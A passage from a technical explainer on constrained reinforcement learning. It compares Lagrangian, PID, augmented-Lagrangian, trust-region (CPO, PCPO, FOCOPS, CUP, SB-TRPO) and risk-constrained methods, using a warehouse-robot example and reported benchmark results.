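| 1 | 0.05 | Fast | 5 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | Fast | 5 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.65 | Fast | 5 | 0.95 |
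| 4 | 0.95 | Fast | 5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.25 | Slow | 1 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 1.15 | Slow | 1 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 1.05 | Slow | 1 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.95 | Fast | 5 | 1.25 |

Round 8 is the same as round 4, so from round 5 onwards the robot repeats three slow rounds and one fast one. The averages over each cycle, a cost of 2 and a reward of 7, match those of the best feasible policy, as they did when λ was an input to the policy. But no round uses that policy, since each one is either well over budget or more cautious than it needs to be.

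The first four rounds all exceed the budget, and a smaller η makes this phase longer. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the total excess so far. λ therefore rises from 0.05 to 1 only after the robot has exceeded the budget by a total of 0.95/0.1 = 9.5 units. With η = 0.01, the total is 95 units, which takes 32 rounds. The convergence proofs require the multiplier to change slowly, but this lets the agent do more harm before the penalty takes effect. Starting λ at 1.25 would avoid the initial phase in this example, but a designer rarely knows the right value in advance.

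### Why the cost oscillates

The cycle is not just a result of the policy switching abruptly. Suppose instead that p, the probability of the fast route, changes gradually. The Lagrangian for this problem has slope 4(1 − λ) in p, so with a policy step size of κ the rates of change per round are

p′ = 4κ·(1 − λ)

λ′ = η·(4p − 1).

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

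p″ = −16κη·(p − 0.25).

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction, so the policy swings around the right mixture and never settles. A larger η makes the swings faster and smaller.

The multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. It rises for as long as the cost is above budget, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the budget. The policy then meets the budget, but the high multiplier keeps pushing the cost down. The multiplier falls for as long as the cost is below budget, so it is at its lowest when the cost rises back to the budget.

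Stooke and colleagues noticed this lag in their training curves and recognised it from control engineering. A controller that responds to accumulated error is called an integral controller, and it typically oscillates like this when badly tuned. They build on Platt and Barr (1988), who showed that curvature in the objective and the constraint can damp the oscillation. The two-route problem has no such damping because reward and cost are both linear in p.

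### PID control of the multiplier

Engineers usually improve an integral controller by adding a proportional and a derivative term, which makes it a PID controller. Stooke and colleagues do this for the multiplier:

λ = max(0, K_I·I + K_P·Δ + K_D·∂).

The designer chooses the three coefficients K_I, K_P and K_D, and the program updates the three terms after each round.

- The integral term I is the running total of J_c − d, which the program never lets fall below zero. With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method. The integral term is still necessary because the other two are zero when the cost sits steadily at the budget, where some penalty is usually needed to hold it.
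- The proportional term Δ is the current excess, J_c − d. It raises λ as soon as the cost goes over budget and lowers it as soon as the cost goes under.
- The derivative term ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous measurement, or zero if the cost has fallen. It can raise λ while the agent is still within budget, and it does not hinder a falling cost.

Suppose the budget is 2, the cost has just risen from 3 to 4, and I is now 7. With K_I = 0.1, K_P = 0.2 and K_D = 0.3, λ is 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.4. If the cost then drops to 2, the last two terms become zero and λ falls to 0.7. An integral controller with the same K_I would have set λ to 0.7 in both rounds.

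In the spring equation, the proportional term adds −16κK_P·p′, a friction force that opposes movement and grows with speed, so p now settles at 0.25 and λ at 1. This works only if the policy changes gradually. An agent that always switched completely to the better route could not settle under any rule for λ, because a mixture is as good as either route only at λ = 1.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method with PPO on Safety Gym. The ordinary Lagrangian method produced oscillations or a slow-settling overshoot in most environments. In a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200. They also totaled the excess cost over training in four environments. The proportional term reduced this total for every K_I below 0.1, making the range of workable settings much wider.

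A high K_I also removes the oscillations, consistent with the spring equation, but it lowers the reward. With K_I = 0.1, noisy cost estimates made the multiplier jump between extremes from one round to the next, so in many rounds the agent learned little about the task. Combining a proportional term with a moderate K_I of 0.001 kept the multiplier fairly steady and the reward high.

The derivative term removed the overshoot that remained. When Stooke and colleagues raised the budget from 10 to 35 partway through training, the term also made the cost climb more gradually towards the new limit, which could give someone monitoring a real robot time to intervene. Because differences between noisy measurements are even noisier, the researchers smoothed the costs and compared each one with the cost 15 rounds earlier.

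They also corrected for the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the ideal multiplier ten times larger, so the multiplier adjusts too slowly under the old settings. To fix this, they rescaled the cost part of the update to be as large as the reward part when λ = 1. Training runs then looked almost the same when rewards were a tenth of their original size or ten times as large. Without such rescaling, λ is a poor guide to the salience of harm because its value depends on the units of reward and cost.

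*Sauté RL* (2022), a paper by another group on a different safety method, did not find the same benefit when it tested PID control for comparison. Even after considerable tuning, PID control did not differ significantly from TRPO-Lagrangian. In one task with a wheeled robot, both earned a reward of 2.91. The average cost during training was 13.7 with PID control, 16.7 with TRPO-Lagrangian and 19.9 with no constraint. The worst 1 per cent of episodes started at a cost of 83 with PID control and 64 with TRPO-Lagrangian. The reported settings include only integral and proportional terms, so the derivative term may not have been tested. PID control clearly damps oscillations where they are the main problem, but these results suggest that they are not always. Later researchers have also tried other controllers, such as active disturbance rejection control (ADRC).

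### Last-iterate convergence

Many theorems about Lagrangian methods concern the average over all rounds, and the two-route cycle succeeds by that standard. After 100 rounds, the average cost is 2.12, and the excess keeps shrinking as the first four rounds become a smaller share of the average. But the designer has to deploy a single policy, and the theorems do not supply one that works.

They supply a mixture policy, which picks one of the stored policies at random before each episode. This requires storage, and Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that it can also be dangerous, because any single policy in the mixture may be far over budget. In the cycle, one policy in four incurs a cost of 5 every time. Averaging the networks' weights is no substitute, because the resulting network may not behave like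 the mixture.

In practice, designers deploy the final policy, which the theorems' guarantees don't cover. If training stops after round 8, the robot always takes the fast route. An algorithm has last-iterate convergence if, for any tolerance ε, enough training produces a final policy whose reward is at most ε below that of the best feasible policy and whose cost is at most ε over budget.

### The augmented Lagrangian

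Lu and colleagues obtain such a guarantee by adding a squared penalty to the Lagrangian. This augmented Lagrangian is a classic tool of constrained optimisation. With one cost and λ > 0, and as long as the cost is not too far below the budget, it is

J_r(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d) − (β/2)·(J_c(π) − d)²,

where β > 0 sets the strength of the squared term. When the cost is more than λ/β below the budget, the cost terms stop affecting the policy, so the agent gains nothing by reducing the cost further.

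The algorithm alternates between finding a policy that nearly maximises this expression for the current λ and raising or lowering λ by β/2 times the excess cost. When the agent is far below the budget, it lowers λ by less than this. In the two-route problem with β = 1, the best policy for a given λ has an excess cost of 1 − λ.

| Iteration | λ | Share of fast trips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 3 |
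| 2 | 0.5 | 37.5% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 31.25% | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 28.1% | 2.125 |

The excess halves each time, and the policy approaches the 25 per cent mixture without oscillating. This works because the squared term curves the objective, so at each λ a particular mixture is better than either route alone. All four policies are over budget, but the guarantee allows this as long as the excess ends up below ε.

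During the policy step, the weight on cost is λ + β·(J_c − d), or zero if that is negative. This has the same form as the integral and proportional terms of a PID controller, and Stooke and colleagues observe that a squared penalty has a similar damping effect. One difference is that the augmented Lagrangian's weight changes with the policy's expected cost, even while λ stays the same. The agent therefore learns from a reward that depends on its current behaviour, and the usual convergence proofs for reinforcement learning do not cover that case.

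Lu and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches tolerance ε in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². Iteration t requires a policy accurate to about 1/t², which takes about t² gradient steps. The total number of gradient steps is therefore proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving the tolerance multiplies it by 64. The proof assumes that the policy stores a separate probability for each action in each state and that every state has some chance of starting an episode. The bound gets much worse when that chance is small, as it would be for almost any large problem.

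The result extends to log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a fixed list of features of the state and action. The rate is the same if the features can represent the required updates almost exactly. An earlier method by Ding and colleagues has the same rate for such policies, but it handles only one constraint and needs an unusual restriction on the policy's probabilities. For small problems with a separate probability for each action, some earlier algorithms have much faster guaranteed rates.

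The theorem does not cover general neural-network policies. In a small grid world, the new algorithm converged smoothly, while a standard Lagrangian method oscillated. With log-linear policies, PPO-Lagrangian did about as well as the new algorithm, although it has no guarantee. Lu and colleagues describe their results on simulated robots with neural-network policies as comparable to those of PPO-Lagrangian. So far, the new algorithm's advantage is mostly in what they can prove about the final policy.

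### Barriers and penalties without a multiplier

Some methods replace the multiplier with a fixed formula for the weight on cost. The table compares them with the methods above by showing the weight each uses in the policy update when the expected cost is x above the budget, so x is negative for a feasible policy.

| Method | Weight on cost |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | w |
| PPO-Lagrangian | λ, which depends on earlier rounds |
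| Augmented Lagrangian | λ + β·x, or 0 if that is negative |
| Logarithmic barrier | b/(−x) if x < 0, otherwise undefined |
| One-sided penalty | w if x > 0, and 0 if x < 0 |
| IP3O | w if x ≥ 0, and w·e^(x/α) if x < 0 |

Interior-point methods add a logarithmic barrier, b·log(d − J_c), to the expected reward, where b is a small positive number. This term falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget. In the two-route problem, the best policy then stops exactly b below the budget, so with b = 0.1 its cost is 1.9 and its reward is 6.9. Stooke and colleagues list three drawbacks: the solution is slightly suboptimal, the designer has to tune b, and the method usually has to start from a feasible policy. An untrained agent may well be over budget, where the logarithm is undefined, and a noisy cost estimate can cause the same problem later.

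The one-sided penalty, w·max(0, J_c − d), selects the right mixture in the two-route problem, but its weight jumps from 0 to w at the budget. An agent therefore learns from reward alone until it exceeds the budget, and then the full weight applies.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) presents IP3O, an algorithm meant to smooth this transition. Above the budget, it penalises each unit of excess cost by w. Below the budget, the penalty becomes a bonus for lower cost. The bonus levels off as the cost falls, so that the agent does not become too cautious to do its task. With α = 1, the weight on cost is still 37 per cent of its full value when the agent is one unit below the budget. Hazra and colleagues criticise earlier penalty methods for acting only after a breach. This criticism applies to the one-sided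 penalty, but not to the logarithmic barrier, which gets stronger as the agent approaches the limit from below.

They report that IP3O balances reward and safety better than earlier algorithms on benchmark tasks. Their theory is less convincing. According to one theorem, IP3O solves the original constrained problem whenever w is at least as large as the ideal multiplier. In the two-route problem the ideal multiplier is 1, but with w = 2 and α = 1 the best policy under IP3O's objective has a cost of 1.31 and a reward of 6.31, while the constrained problem's solution has a cost of 2 and a reward of 7. The gap arises because the bonus for staying below the budget pushes the policy's cost below it. A smaller α reduces the gap (with α = 0.1 the cost is 1.93) but brings back the sudden change in weight that the bonus was meant to smooth out.

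## Trust-region and projection methods: keeping each update within the budget

A Lagrangian method raises the multiplier only after the agent has gone over budget, so in the two-route cycle the robot exceeded its budget in each of the first four rounds. Trust-region and projection methods aim to keep every policy the agent uses during training within budget, not only the last one. To do this, the program must predict a new policy's cost before the agent tries it.

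Keeping each update within the budget is easy in the two-route problem. Suppose the robot starts by always taking the slow route, and each update can change p, the probability of the fast route, by at most 0.1. The program has the formula for the expected cost, 1 + 4p, so it raises p to 0.1, 0.2 and then 0.25, where it stops. The expected costs are 1.4, 1.8 and 2, so no policy exceeds the budget of 2.

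### Predicting the cost of a new policy

In a larger problem, the program only has data from the current policy, π_k. An exact formula links its cost to that of any other policy π:

J_c(π) = J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

A_c is the cost advantage under the current policy, and the average is over the states that π would visit and the actions it would choose there. The program can compute the actions, but the states π would visit are unknown until the agent has used π.

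Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, averaged over the states that the current policy visits instead. The resulting estimate is good if the two policies behave alike. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in state s is

KL(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)·log( π(a|s) / π_k(a|s) ).

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical and grows as they diverge. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) keeps the average KL divergence over the visited states below a limit δ, and the policies that satisfy this limit form the trust region. With δ = 0.01, a robot that takes the fast route half the time could increase that to about 57 per cent in one update.

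They also proved that the estimate of J_c(π) is too low by at most

√2·γ·ε_c·√KL / (1 − γ)².

Here KL is the average divergence. ε_c is the largest absolute value, in any state, of the cost advantage averaged over the new policy's actions in that state.

This suggests a fully safe update, in which the estimated cost plus the worst-case error must fit within the budget. If the first policy is feasible and the estimates are exact, every later policy is feasible too. But the steps would be tiny. With γ = 0.99 and ε_c = 1, a policy 5 units below the budget could change by a divergence of only about 0.00000013, even if the estimated cost stayed the same. CPO therefore drops the error term. It picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those inside the trust region whose estimated cost is within the budget.

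### The CPO update

A neural network has too many parameters for the program to solve even this problem exactly, so CPO simplifies it. Let u be the change in the network's parameters, and let e = J_c(π_k) − d be the current excess over the budget, which is negative for a policy below budget. The program estimates two gradients, g for reward and b for cost, which give the effect of a small change in each parameter. The update is then to

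maximise gᵀu, subject to e + bᵀu ≤ 0 and ½·uᵀHu ≤ δ.

Reward and cost are now linear in u. The KL divergence needs a quadratic approximation because its value and slope are both zero at u = 0. The Fisher information matrix H is the curvature of the KL divergence at that point, so it measures how strongly each change in the parameters alters the agent's behaviour.

As with the Lagrangian, each constraint gets a multiplier, λ for cost and τ for the trust region. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

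u = H⁻¹(g − λ·b) / τ.

The update is therefore still a weighted combination of reward and cost. What differs is the source of the weight. A Lagrangian method carries λ over from earlier rounds, whereas CPO computes it afresh for each update. With q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b, and when both constraints bind, the solution is

τ = √[ (q − r²/s) / (2δ − e²/s) ] and λ = (r + τ·e)/s.

If the ordinary reward step would stay within the budget anyway, λ is zero.

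For example, a policy might have two parameters. Raising either one by 1 adds 1 to the reward, but raising the second also adds 1 to the cost. The trust region allows any change of length up to 1.

| Cost relative to the budget | Change in the two parameters | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 below | (0.87, 0.50) | 0.42 |
| Exactly on it | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0.5 above | (0.87, −0.50) | 1.58 |
| 1.5 above | No feasible update | None |

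In the last row, even the best update can reduce the cost by only 1. In general, the largest reduction inside the trust region is √(2δ·s), and if the excess is larger, no feasible update exists. CPO then takes a recovery step,

u = −√(2δ/s)·H⁻¹b,

which reduces cost as fast as the trust region permits and ignores reward. In the example this is (0, −1).

Before applying either kind of step, the program runs a line search. It recomputes the estimated cost and the divergence for the changed network, using the data it already has, and shortens the step until both are acceptable. It also uses an iterative procedure called the conjugate gradient method to approximate H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b without computing H⁻¹ directly, since a network with 5,000 parameters has an H with 25 million entries.

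Recovery can be slow because the trust region prevents sudden falls in cost as well as sudden rises. Suppose the warehouse robot begins by always taking the fast route, again with a maximum change of 0.1 per update. After seven recovery steps it takes the fast route 30 per cent of the time, at a cost of 2.2. The eighth update can reach the 25 per cent mixture, which brings the robot within budget. With 30 episodes per update, it has by then run 240 episodes with policies that exceed the budget.

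### What the worst-case bound is worth

Because CPO drops the error term, a new policy can exceed the budget by as much as that term. Achiam and colleagues prove that

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_c / (1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_c = 1, the allowed excess is 0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. A typical budget is 25. If each step costs at most 1, no policy's discounted cost can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so with these numbers the bound excludes no policy. In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues used budgets between 0.1 and 10 and a discount factor of 0.995, for which the same calculation gives about 5,600.

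A smaller trust region reduces the allowed excess, but not by enough. With ε_c still at 1, δ would have to be about 0.000003 to bring the excess down to 25. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because ε_c tends to shrink as the new policy gets closer to the old one. But the theorem also assumes that the program solves the original problem exactly, with exact averages, and it does not cover recovery steps.

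The theorem shows that the possible excess over the budget disappears as the trust region shrinks, which is a good reason to design the algorithm this way. But designers need experiments to find out how far over budget a particular robot will go, because the theorem doesn't predict that amount.

### How cost gets past the constraint

The linear approximation is one source of error. Suppose a single network output θ sets the probability of taking the fast route, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is an S-shaped curve. At p = 0.1 the cost is 1.4, and its slope in θ is 0.36. A straight line predicts that raising θ by 1.67 would bring the cost to the budget of 2, but the curve steepens along the way, so the true cost would be 2.48. A trust region of 0.01 limits the rise in θ to 0.47, where the prediction is only 0.03 too low. As Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) point out in *CSPO*, the error shrinks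 with the square of the step, while the intended change shrinks only in proportion to it.

The line search would also catch this mistake, because it uses the network's actual new probabilities, but it can't catch errors in the data. In one of the CPO experiments, each update used 50,000 steps in episodes of 1,000, or about 50 episodes. If the cost per episode had a standard deviation of 20, the measured average would typically be off by about 3 units, against a budget of 10. The line search reuses the same episodes, so it repeats the same error. Since the algorithm pushes cost up to the budget whenever that earns more reward, errors that are equally likely in either direction would leave the true cost over budget about half the time.

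The cost advantages are estimates too. Achiam and colleagues found that, for the more complex robots, weighting distant costs too heavily made the estimated cost gradient much too large. The algorithm then took unsafe steps, probably because an inflated gradient makes a small correction look sufficient.

Cost shaping addresses all of these problems by adding a safety margin. A second network predicts the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and the program adds this prediction to the cost. The agent then incurs a cost for coming close to danger as well as for reaching it.

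The CPO experiments used simulated robots that had to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept cost close to the budget throughout training. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually ended within budget but strayed from it during training. In one task, the Lagrangian method's cost was roughly on target until about update 350, when a four-legged robot learned to run and the cost spiked. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within budget but could greatly reduce its return. CPO exceeded the budget only slightly, and cost shaping removed almost all of that excess. These results are far better than the bound suggests, although Ray and colleagues later found that simpler Lagrangian methods were competitive with CPO on Safety Gym.

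### PCPO: a reward step, then a projection

CPO stops learning the task while it recovers. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed PCPO to avoid this by splitting each update in two. The program first takes the best reward step u_r inside the trust region, as if there were no budget. If the result is over budget, the program then projects it, which means that it moves to the nearest policy whose estimated cost is within the budget:

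u = u_r − max(0, (e + bᵀu_r)/(bᵀL⁻¹b))·L⁻¹b.

The matrix L defines what "nearest" means.

In the two-parameter example, the reward step is (0.71, 0.71). If the agent starts 1.5 above the budget, the projection changes the total update to (0.71, −1.5), which brings the agent back within the estimated budget while still improving the part of the task that adds no cost. The total update is longer than the trust region allows because the limit applies only to the reward step. Likewise, the warehouse robot that always takes the fast route could move to the 25 per cent mixture in one update instead of eight.

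That speed is safe in the two-route problem because the cost estimate is exact. In a larger problem, a long projection can move the policy to where the estimate is inaccurate. Yang and colleagues prove the same bound as CPO's for a policy that starts within budget. For a policy that starts over budget, δ in the bound becomes δ + e²/(2·bᵀH⁻¹b), so the guarantee weakens as the excess e grows. CPO's update becomes infeasible only if the excess is too large for one update to remove, although Yang and colleagues write that it becomes infeasible when the current policy violates the constraint.

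The projection can minimise either the KL divergence (L = H), which changes behaviour the least, or the ordinary distance between parameters (L equal to the identity matrix). Suppose two parameters affect cost equally, but the second affects behaviour more, with a curvature of 9 instead of 1. To reduce cost by 1, the KL projection lowers the first parameter by 0.9 and the second by 0.1, for a divergence of 0.45. The parameter-distance projection lowers both by 0.5, for a divergence of 1.25.

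So the KL projection should disturb the learned task less, and in the experiments it gave steadier improvements in reward. Projection by parameter distance made reward fluctuate but kept the constraint better. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the KL projection's dependence on H⁻¹, which makes the correction point in a poor direction when the estimate of H is bad or when H has both very large and very small curvatures. The performance bounds apply only to the KL version.

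They report 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier methods and about 15 per cent more reward across four tasks, two with robots and two with simulated traffic. Each result comes from five runs. However, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, read the same results as showing no consistent advantage over CPO.

Belouadah and colleagues use a milder form of the parameter projection. Their algorithm, CSPO, keeps a Lagrangian multiplier and adds an extra weight on cost of α·e/‖b‖² when the agent is over budget. Setting α = 1 gives the full correction back to the budget. They choose a smaller α to remove only part of the excess at each update, because noisy gradients can make the full correction overshoot. The extra weight is smaller where cost changes steeply with the parameters, because ‖b‖ is larger there.

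### FOCOPS and CUP: doing without the matrix

Both CPO and PCPO need H, which makes each update expensive and adds another approximation. FOCOPS, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues proposed, avoids it by solving for the action probabilities first and the network's parameters afterwards. If the program could set each probability freely, the solution to CPO's problem would be

π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s)·exp( [A_r(s, a) − λ·A_c(s, a)] / τ ).

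Actions with a good combined advantage become more likely, and a larger τ makes the change smaller. For example, a robot takes the fast route half the time. The fast route has reward and cost advantages of 2, and the slow route has −2 for both. With τ = 5, the formula lowers the probability of the fast route from 50 to 40 per cent if λ = 1.5, and raises it to 60 per cent if λ = 0.5.

The program then trains the network to match π* with ordinary gradient descent. It skips states where the policy has already changed by more than δ and stops when the average change exceeds δ.

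Finding the exact λ and τ would take too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues keep τ fixed and adjust λ after each round with the usual Lagrangian rule. FOCOPS therefore lacks CPO's most distinctive feature, a multiplier computed from scratch for each update, and its λ can lag behind changes in the cost. FOCOPS has the same worst-case bound as CPO, but the bound applies to π*, which the network only approximates.

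Zhang and colleagues compared the algorithms on six walking and swimming robots. The budgets were half the speed that an unconstrained agent reached.

| Robot | Budget | CPO: reward, cost | FOCOPS: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 1406, 100.25 | 1830, 102.75 |
| Half-cheetah | 151.99 | 1471, 150.05 | 1612, 152.36 |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 1167, 80.39 | 1953, 81.84 |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 3953, 15.83 | 4530, 18.63 |
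| Swimmer | 24.52 | 20.3, 23.88 | 31.9, 25.29 |
| Walker | 81.89 | 1040, 78.12 | 2486, 81.27 |

FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO on all six tasks. But CPO always finished within budget, while FOCOPS went slightly over on two tasks, by about 3 per cent for the swimmer and much less for the half-cheetah. CPO's lower speeds may explain part of the difference in reward, but hardly all of it, since the hopper's reward differed by two thirds and its cost by less than 2 per cent.

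*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduces CUP, which, like PCPO, takes a reward step followed by a projection. CUP carries out both by gradient descent on the estimated reward and cost, without linear or quadratic approximations. The paper's main theoretical contribution is bounds that cover generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the usual way to blend short-range and long-range estimates of an advantage. Earlier algorithms used GAE in practice, but their bounds did not cover it.

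The new bound reduces to CPO's when it uses only one-step estimates. When it blends in longer-range estimates, it contains a term proportional to the number of states, so it gives no finite limit for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. An earlier paper on the algorithm, *CUP* (2022), claims a bound that grows with 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1/(1 − γ)². But that bound also contains a coefficient that the algorithm sets at each update, so the two formulas are hard to compare directly.

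### SB-TRPO: aiming for zero cost

All these algorithms work best when the budget leaves some room. If the budget is zero, almost every policy in training exceeds it, and CPO spends most of its time in recovery. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, show that this can permanently limit the agent's reward. In their example, the agent must enter a second state to earn a reward, and one of the two actions there is unsafe. The ideal policy enters and picks the safe action. CPO's recovery step lowers cost as fast as possible, partly by making the agent less likely to enter the second state, and later updates never undo this. If the agent enters half the time at the start, its final reward is at most half of the best possible.

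At each update, SB-TRPO estimates the largest cost reduction available inside the trust region and requires only a fraction β of it, normally 0.75. It can use the rest of the permitted change to increase reward. Setting β to 1 gives CPO with a zero budget. For problems with finitely many states and exact updates, Wagner and colleagues prove that cost converges to its lowest possible value. If β is below 1, reward also converges to the highest value that any policy with that cost can earn.

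In practice, SB-TRPO computes the best reward step and the best cost step separately, then mixes them with just enough of the cost step to meet the requirement. In the two-parameter example, with a budget of zero and a current cost of 1.5, CPO's recovery step is (0, −1) and SB-TRPO's mixture is (0.10, −0.75). The exact solution, (0.66, −0.75), reduces cost by the same amount but gains more on the first parameter. Wagner and colleagues accept the smaller gain because computing the exact solution is numerically fragile for large networks.

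SB-TRPO and ten other algorithms were trained on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost budget of zero. The table gives reward and then cost for four of the tasks.

| Method | Car Circle | Car Push | Point Goal | Swimmer Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5, 0.28 | 0.53, 14 | 2.4, 18 | 49, 0.87 |
| CPO | 0.96, 0.98 | −1.4, 4.2 | −1.5, 9.3 | −3.8, 0.016 |
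| PCPO | 12, 4.4 | −0.58, 17 | −1.6, 18 | −8.2, 73 |
| FOCOPS | 8.4, 3.9 | 0.07, 35 | 6.5, 88 | 20, 3.0 |
| CUP | 9.6, 48 | −0.03, 85 | 7.2, 110 | 38, 0.14 |

SB-TRPO came close to zero cost on the circle and velocity tasks while earning a useful reward. On the pushing and goal tasks its cost was between 8 and 18, and about a third of its episodes on the goal tasks included at least one unsafe step. CPO was safer there, but its reward was negative. Wagner and colleagues also compared the direction of the updates with the reward gradient on Car Circle. CPO's updates were mostly at right angles to the gradient or pointed away from it, as expected of an algorithm stuck in recovery. SB-TRPO's were mostly 60 to 70 degrees from it.

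The comparison puts the older algorithms at a disadvantage, because they were designed for positive budgets. But when Wagner and colleagues raised the budget to 15, these algorithms became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned slightly more reward but were clearly less safe.

SB-TRPO also gives up CPO's original aim of keeping each update within the budget. Its updates reduce cost gradually from wherever the agent starts, and Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting, where unsafe steps do no real damage. They recommend additional safeguards even when the finished policy is in use.

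## Limits on single actions, whole episodes and rare severe harms

Every method so far limits only the average cost, so it can allow rare but severe harm. If the warehouse robot finishes 24 episodes without touching anything, then spends 600 steps of the next one pressing against a person, the average cost per episode is 600/25 = 24, which is within a budget of 25.

Training can produce a policy whose costs vary widely between episodes even when the environment's transitions are deterministic. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) built a double-pendulum task in which earning reward conflicts with avoiding cost. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO both learned to favour reward from some starting positions and safety from others. Both met the budget on average, but their costs varied widely, and in some episodes the agent behaved much like one trained with no constraint.

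A designer can apply a stricter limit to the share of bad episodes, the average cost of the worst episodes, every episode, or every step.

| Limit | In the 25 episodes | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 25 | 24 | Yes |
| At most 5% of episodes cost more than 25 | 4% | Yes |
| At most 1% of episodes cost more than 25 | 4% | No |
| The worst 4% of episodes average at most 25 | 600 | No |
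| Every episode costs at most 25 | The highest cost is 600 | No |
| No unsafe step | 600 unsafe steps | No |

### Chance constraints and conditional value at risk

A limit on the share of costly episodes is a chance constraint, P(C > d) ≤ δ, where C is an episode's total cost. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, relate it to the value at risk (VaR) at level α, the smallest cost that at least a share α of episodes do not exceed. In the example, the VaR is 0 at the 95 per cent level and 600 at the 97 per cent level. VaR suits a clear-cut failure, such as hitting an obstacle, but it does not measure how bad the worst episodes are. If the bad episodes had cost 6,000 instead of 600, the share of episodes over budget would still be 4 per cent.

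The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst 1 − α share of episodes:

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / (1 − α) }.

With α = 0.96 and ν = 0, this gives 24/0.04 = 600, and no other ν gives less. The worst 5 per cent of episodes average 480, because they include some harmless ones, and the worst 10 per cent average 240. With α = 0, the CVaR is the ordinary average of 24. The value of α therefore sets a point between the average case and the worst case.

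Chow and colleagues train agents under either constraint with a Lagrangian method. For CVaR, the method adjusts ν along with the policy and the multiplier. It also adds the cost so far to the agent's state, because whether one more collision matters depends on how many came before. The method needs a cost signal but no model of the environment. They prove that it converges to a locally optimal policy if some policy stays strictly below the limit and every episode ends within a fixed time. The proof does not bound the cost during training.

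If each training round has 30 episodes, a kind of episode that happens once in a hundred will appear in only about one round in four. Sootla and colleagues tested whether a CVaR constraint could approximate a limit on every episode. The constraint failed on a robot-arm task. It was more competitive on tasks with wheeled robots, but a significant number of episodes still went over budget.

### A multiplier for each state

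An ordinary Lagrangian method gives cost the same weight in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) argue that this tends to make an agent too cautious in safe regions while leaving it unsafe near hazards. Ma and Guan (*Feasible Actor-Critic*, 2021) had already trained a neural network to output a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state s, with a limit on the expected cost from each starting state. If the robot's one bad episode in 25 always begins at the same loading bay, the expected cost from that bay is 600, so λ rises there and can stay low elsewhere. Some states have no safe policy, as when the robot is already sliding towards a shelf. The agent then learns the safest policy available, and the multiplier indicates that the state is infeasible.

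Multiplier networks oscillate even more than single multipliers do. When the program raises λ at a hazard, the network may also raise it at safe states nearby. When the policy changes and the agent visits different states, further training can erase a penalty that is still needed. Zhang and colleagues combine the squared penalty of an augmented Lagrangian with a new update for the network. For each sampled state the program computes a target,

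max(0, λ(s) + ρ·F(s)),

and trains the network to match it. F(s) is the expected discounted number of unsafe steps from s, and ρ is the strength of the squared penalty. On eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, this reduced the oscillations and gave a better overall balance of reward and cost than seven other algorithms.

The method requires a label, safe or unsafe, for each state the agent visits, and its guarantee covers only the policy that training ends with. The proof assumes that expected reward is a concave function of the policy and that F is a convex function of it, which is not generally true. Occupancy measures avoid this problem for an average budget, but Zhang and colleagues explain that the argument is hard to extend to a limit at every state.

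They also relaxed the limit in their experiments from F(s) ≤ 0 to F(s) ≤ 0.1 to keep the agent from becoming too cautious. With their discount factor of 0.99, this permits a 10 per cent chance of an immediate unsafe step, or an unsafe step that is certain to happen 230 steps ahead. The agent therefore still had a small budget for expected harm, but the budget applied separately at each state.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses state-wise multipliers to train robots from human corrections. The constraint limits how far the robot's policy may depart from the human's actions in each state. This limit is proportional to the spread of those actions, so the robot has more freedom where the human was less consistent.

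### The safety layer

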